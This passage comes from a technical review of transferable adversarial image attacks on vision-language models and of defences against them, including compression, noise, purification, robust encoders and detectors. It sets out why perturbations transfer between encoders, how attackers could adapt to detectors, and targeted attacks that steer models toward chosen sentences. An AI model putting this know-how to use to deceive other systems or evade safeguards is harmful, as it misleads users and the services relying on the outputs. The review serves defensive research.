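| LAION, patch size 16 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Perturbations computed on models with large patches transfer well to models with small patches, but not the reverse. A fine pattern that suits 16-pixel patches may largely cancel out within a 32-pixel patch, while a coarse pattern survives when the encoder cuts it into smaller pieces. A victim with large patches would therefore resist all but large-patch surrogates, as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the large-patch pair did worst, behaved more like victims with small patches.

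Claude's encoder could have a patch size of 32, or it could use 16-pixel patches, with a connector that then merges two-by-two blocks of patches, as Qwen3-VL's does. Either design would give the language model one vector for every 32-by-32-pixel block, and the attack results are consistent with both. Something else about Claude's image processing could also produce the same pattern.

The explanation fits newer Claude models less well. Yuan and colleagues computed images on ViT-B/16 alone, with a patch size of 16. FRA-Attack succeeded on 23% of these images against Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% against GPT-5.4, but it should have done worse on Claude if Claude still responded only to coarse patterns. M-Attack-V2 also did slightly better on Claude, though that difference could be chance. Anthropic may have changed how Claude processes images between Claude 4.0 and 4.6. That would also explain why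 M-Attack began to work, even though two of its three surrogates use smaller patches.

### Resolution, training and refusals

Resolution could change how much of the original image each patch covers. Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used originals of 224 by 224 pixels. If a commercial service enlarges one of these to 448 by 448 before encoding it, a patch 14 pixels wide spans only 7 original pixels, and the surrogates will have processed the same pattern at a different scale. Random cropping should make M-Attack less sensitive to this difference, because it enlarges each crop by a different amount. None of the three panels tests the same images at several resolutions, so the effect on commercial models is unknown.

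A company could change a model's resistance deliberately, by training it on adversarial images, or accidentally, by replacing the encoder for unrelated reasons. The reversal between GPT and Claude looks more like an accidental change. A company that had deliberately made Claude 4.0 resistant would probably have kept that resistance in Claude 4.6, whereas a new encoder could easily lose it. Some companies may also have stopped using a separate encoder, as the makers of several open models have.

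Refusals are harder to assess because the large panels do not count them. Under the later scoring rules, a refusal like those from Bing Chat in 2023 gets a low judge score, as does a correct description of the original image. A model that often refuses noisy pictures would therefore appear resistant, even if its encoder were easy to fool.

Some models instead describe the image as altered. In examples from Nie and colleagues, Seed 2.0 called one image distorted and glitched but still reported the boats from the target. It called the mixture of sheep and motorboat a "surreal edited image". Seed 2.0 was the hardest of the 24 models to fool, possibly because it detects both the target's content and enough of the original to give a mixed description, which the judge scores lower. These are a few chosen examples, so they cannot show how often this happens.

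### Reasoning does not reliably help

Some VLMs can reason in writing before they answer, but tests have found that this gives them almost no help in noticing that a picture makes no sense.

In the cleanest test of how reasoning affects attack success, Yuan and colleagues ran four attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the success rate in six of the 12 combinations of attack and model, lowered it in five and left one unchanged. The largest change was 3.8 percentage points, and the average change was zero. M-Attack's success rate fell from 23.4% to 23.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 49.2% to 45.6% on Claude, and stayed at 26.8% on Gemini.

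Nie and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from none to extra-high. More reasoning did not consistently lower the success rate of either O-Attack or MPCAttack. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify the attack, and they cite an image that fooled GPT-5.5 only when it reasoned. A six-point rise is too small to support this conclusion if the test used 100 images, as the whole percentages suggest. The single image is also weak evidence, because a model can answer differently when shown the same image again.

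Older tests suggest the same, though they compare different models rather than one model in two modes. M-Attack worked well on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and did no worse on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking than on Claude 3.5, which lacks that mode. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against o3 and 99% against GPT-4o. Each model's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 91% of the images, but o3's matched all of them for 23% and GPT-4o's for 40%. The attack conveyed the subject equally well to both models but conveyed somewhat less detail to o3.

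Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack takes effect before reasoning begins, so longer reasoning does not recover the original picture. o3 could in principle do better because it can use software tools to enlarge part of a picture and re-examine it. The M-Attack-V2 paper reports that o3 sometimes flagged a picture as suspicious and zoomed in, but that the attack still nearly always succeeded. Zooming may be a poor check against these attacks because M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 optimise the perturbation so that enlarged crops also resemble the target.

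The prompts in these tests were mostly requests for a short description, which give a model little reason to check whether the image is reliable. None of the tests included a warning that someone might have altered the image, or other information that contradicted the target. Reasoning could be more useful when a model has either.

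## Practical consequences and defences

The practical importance of these attacks depends partly on whether a person would notice the altered picture. The budget is only a rough guide to visibility because it limits the largest change to a pixel value, not the average. At a budget of 16, or 6.3% of the pixel range, the M-Attack paper reports an average change of 5.9% for SSA-CWA, 4.8% for AnyAttack and 3.0% for M-Attack. People also notice changes more easily on a clear sky than on fur or grass.

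The M-Attack-V2 paper reports a small human study in which participants judged the attack's images visually comparable to M-Attack's and better than those of other attacks. This comparison doesn't show how often people would notice the changes in ordinary use, when they have no original to compare against and no reason to look for them.

Smaller budgets make the changes fainter but the attacks weaker. These are M-Attack's success rates on 100 images, at the lenient judge-score threshold of 0.3:

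| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Newer attacks need smaller perturbations. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack at three perturbation budgets on six commercial models from 2026, with a success threshold of 0.5. The table gives average success rates.

| Budget | M-Attack | O-Attack | O-Attack's average change |
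|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 48% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 30% | 67% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 40% | 81% | 3.7% |

O-Attack outperformed M-Attack while using half the perturbation budget. Very faint changes still often fail, though, as the low success rates on GPT-6 models at a budget of 4 show. Visibility matters less when software passes images to a model without anyone looking at them.

### Wrong answers and second opinions

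An adversarial image can make a model answer questions wrongly as well as caption the image wrongly. In Nie and colleagues' question-answering test on six commercial models, O-Attack cut average accuracy from 61% to 16%, and M-Attack cut it to 29%. Under O-Attack, accuracy ranged from 7% for Claude 4.6 to 22% for Gemini 3.1. The attack did not use the questions, so an attacker doesn't need to know what a user will ask. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers fitted the target picture.

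Asking a second model is a weak safeguard, because the same image often misleads both. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original image showed a butterfly and the target image showed a person asleep among cats. Given the altered butterfly image, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok all described the sleeping person and the cats.

The success rates support the same point as that example, which was chosen for display. O-Attack's rates of 77% on GPT-5.4 and 82% on Claude 4.6 add up to 159%, so at least 59% of the images must have succeeded against both. By the same reasoning, at least 40% succeeded against all three of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

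Nie and colleagues also found that adversarial images can mislead recent commercial models in image moderation.

In all these experiments, researchers sent their images straight to a model. The results show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often such attacks happen. Websites and messaging services often compress or resize pictures, which may weaken a perturbation before it reaches a model. A company can also compress or resize images deliberately as a defence.

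### Compression, resizing and noise

JPEG compression applies the discrete cosine transform, as SSA does, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step. The steps are usually larger for high frequencies. If a coefficient is 37 and the step is 10, JPEG rounds it to 40. A perturbation that raises the coefficient to 39 disappears because 39 also rounds to 40, while one that raises it to 46 survives because 46 rounds to 50. Compression therefore removes faint, fine patterns more reliably than strong or coarse ones, but it can remove details that the model needs, such as small print.

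Random resizing and padding instead move the perturbation relative to the encoder's patch grid. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025, not the AnyAttack group) describe compression and resizing as partial remedies in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*. Both take little compute, but transfer attacks are already designed to handle similar changes. M-Attack enlarges a different crop at each step, and FRA-Attack filters out much of the fine pattern that compression would remove. In the earlier tests on classifiers, ordinary resizing and cropping raised accuracy under attack by less than two points.

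Adding random noise to the picture is another defence that takes little compute. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested it on LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Attacks using LLaVA's own gradients reduced its performance almost to zero. Adding noise restored performance to about the level of models with specially trained encoders and had little effect on performance on unaltered pictures.

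Strong noise moved the visual vectors of adversarial images closer to those of the originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. An attack on LLaVA moves a picture to an unusual position in the encoder's space, which seems to be less stable than the position of an ordinary photograph.

Malik and colleagues call this a practical black-box defence, but their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only knowledge of the noise. The defence still helped considerably against an attacker who expects noise and averages the gradient over many noisy copies, though they acknowledge that it fails against an attacker with full access who adapts to it completely.

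Noise may help less against transfer attacks. SSA already adds noise to each copy of the image before computing a gradient, so its perturbations have to work despite some noise. The attacks in the tests used LLaVA's own gradients, so the results don't measure how much of the benefit would remain against transfer attacks.

Malik and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the prompt, saying either that someone might have altered the image or that someone definitely had. Against their strongest attack, these warnings helped the ordinary LLaVA only marginally. LLaVA is an older model, though, and recent ones might benefit more.

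### Purification

Purification methods try to remove the perturbation before the model answers. DiffPure adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use other kinds of image generator. The generator has to run on every image and may replace real details with plausible but invented ones. Zhang and colleagues say that existing purification methods are often unreliable on VLMs or require too much computation.

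Their own method, F3, doesn't need a separate generator. It uses the attention that the language model pays to each visual vector when it produces the first token of its answer. Attacks change this pattern. F3 therefore moves the picture in the direction that brings its attention closer to a reference:

purified image = x′ − γ · sign( gradient of ‖A(x′) − A(reference)‖ )

Here x′ is the adversarial image, A is the attention pattern and γ is the step size. The update is the fast gradient sign method, used for defence. The ideal reference would be the original image, but the defender doesn't have it, so F3 uses a copy of the adversarial image with random noise added. The noise tends to move the attention part of the way back to its original pattern.

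Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on the open model InstructBLIP, using 1,000 image-question pairs and the original picture as the reference. The attack had cut the model's score from 76 to 25. The table shows the effect of purification at each maximum step size.

| Largest step | Score | Distance from the original's attention |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 25 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 31 | 10.9 |
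| 16 | 37 | 9.7 |
| 32 | 46 | 7.9 |

Purification recovered less than half of the lost score, even with the ideal reference and changes twice as large as the usual attack budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to better-aligned attention. But when the largest step was 8, the score rose even though attention moved slightly further from that of the original image. The added changes may therefore help partly by disrupting the adversarial perturbation, as random noise does.

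The F3 paper reports that the defence works on four families of open VLMs, including against attacks adapted to it. However, the attack in the table used InstructBLIP's own gradients and penalised large changes to the image. Such a perturbation may be only just strong enough to work, which would make it easier to undo than one computed on several surrogates with the full budget. F3 also needs the model's weights, so the provider of a commercial model could add it but a customer could not.

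### Encoders that resist small changes

A more thorough defence is to replace the encoder. FARE starts with an ordinary CLIP encoder and trains a copy of it to keep the embedding of an altered picture close to CLIP's embedding of the original:

minimise the average of [ the largest ‖f_new(x + δ) − f_CLIP(x)‖² within the budget ]

The part in brackets is essentially the attack that Dong and colleagues used on Bard, but aimed at the encoder being trained. Because the new embeddings stay close to CLIP's, a company can swap the encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that staying so close to CLIP also limits how resistant the encoder can become.

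AdvXL instead trains encoders on adversarial versions of a very large collection of captioned pictures. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA around these encoders. They compared the models on captioning and question answering, using a budget of 8 and a series of attacks in which later attacks targeted the pictures the model still handled well. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

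| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 1 | 55% | 0% |
| FARE | 88 | 13 | 49% | 14% |
| AdvXL-G | 86 | 34 | 46% | 22% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96 | 42 | 52% | 26% |

AdvXLCLIP-L had the highest scores under attack and lost the least on unaltered images. It learned only from captioned images. AdvXL-G is the larger encoder, but it had further training on ImageNet's labels, which may have weakened its ability to connect images with language.

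Robust image encoders reduce accuracy most on tasks that depend on fine detail. On questions that require reading text in a picture, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 43% with CLIP to 39% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31% with FARE and 23% with AdvXL-G. FARE also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was present.

The attacker in these tests knows the defence completely and has the defended model's weights, so the results are stronger evidence than those from the tests of noise. The problem is still far from solved, since even the best encoder in the table lost more than half of its caption score and half of its accuracy on questions.

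The encoders differed more against targeted attacks. Malik and colleagues used 25 pictures to try to make the model output three specific sentences, including a request to reset a password. The attack succeeded almost every time with CLIP. FARE gave some protection at a perturbation budget of 4 but little at 8, while AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both.

### Transfer to defended models

A transfer attacker may not have access to the defended encoder. Malik and colleagues computed untargeted adversarial images on versions of LLaVA with different encoders and tested the images from each version on the others. The table gives caption scores on COCO at a budget of 8.

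| Images computed on LLaVA with | Victim with CLIP | Victim with FARE | Victim with AdvXL-H | Victim with AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |

Images that ruined the captions of the CLIP version had almost no effect on those of the other three, even though all four versions used the same language model. This is some of the clearest evidence that transfer between VLMs depends on the encoder.

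Transfer is also lopsided. Images computed with FARE cut the CLIP version's score from 126 to 45, while images computed with CLIP hardly affected the FARE version. Images computed with adversarially trained surrogates also transferred better in the tests on 36 classifiers. Publishing a resistant encoder may therefore also help attackers by giving them a better surrogate for ordinary models.

An attack built on one surrogate is a weak test of a defence, so Malik and colleagues also used SSA-CWA with five surrogates, none of them a resistant encoder, and a budget of 16. They asked each model to describe 100 images and used GPT-4 to judge whether each description named the main object correctly. The models with AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10% to 12% more accurate than the closest other resistant models, but with only 100 images, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The SSA-CWA test also did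 not cover an attacker who knew of the defence and added the public AdvXL encoders to the surrogates.

Companies can't easily get the same protection while keeping CLIP. When Malik and colleagues trained the rest of LLaVA on adversarial images but kept CLIP as the encoder, the caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100 to 55, and the model still failed under their strongest attack. Using CLIP and AdvXL-G side by side preserved the score on unaltered COCO pictures, but an attacker then needs to mislead only the weaker encoder. A simpler attack reduced the score to 11, compared with 76 for AdvXL-G alone.

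The best results in these tests required training a VLM around a resistant encoder, which is expensive for a company with a commercial model. Malik and colleagues defended only open models much smaller than GPT-5.4 or Claude 4.6, so it is unknown how much fine detail models of that size would lose.

### Detection and refusal

A service could also leave the model unchanged and try to detect adversarial images. Bing Chat's refusals in 2023 show that this can stop some attacks. A detector could use the consistent differences in attention that Zhang and colleagues found between original and adversarial images. Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the visual vectors of adversarial images much further than those of ordinary ones, so a detector could also encode each image with and without noise and flag those whose vectors move unusually far.

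An attacker who knew of such a detector could add a penalty for that movement to the attack's objective. Attacks that average over noisy copies may already produce more stable images. The signal also disappeared in the LLaVA that Malik and colleagues built around AdvXLCLIP-L and trained on adversarial images, because noise moved the vectors of original and adversarial images about equally.

False alarms are also a problem, since nearly all the pictures a service receives are likely to be harmless. If 100 of a million pictures are adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones would flag 90 adversarial pictures and 9,999 ordinary ones. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, so refusing every flagged picture would mostly affect ordinary users. Asking for another photograph, or having a person check important cases, would do less harm.
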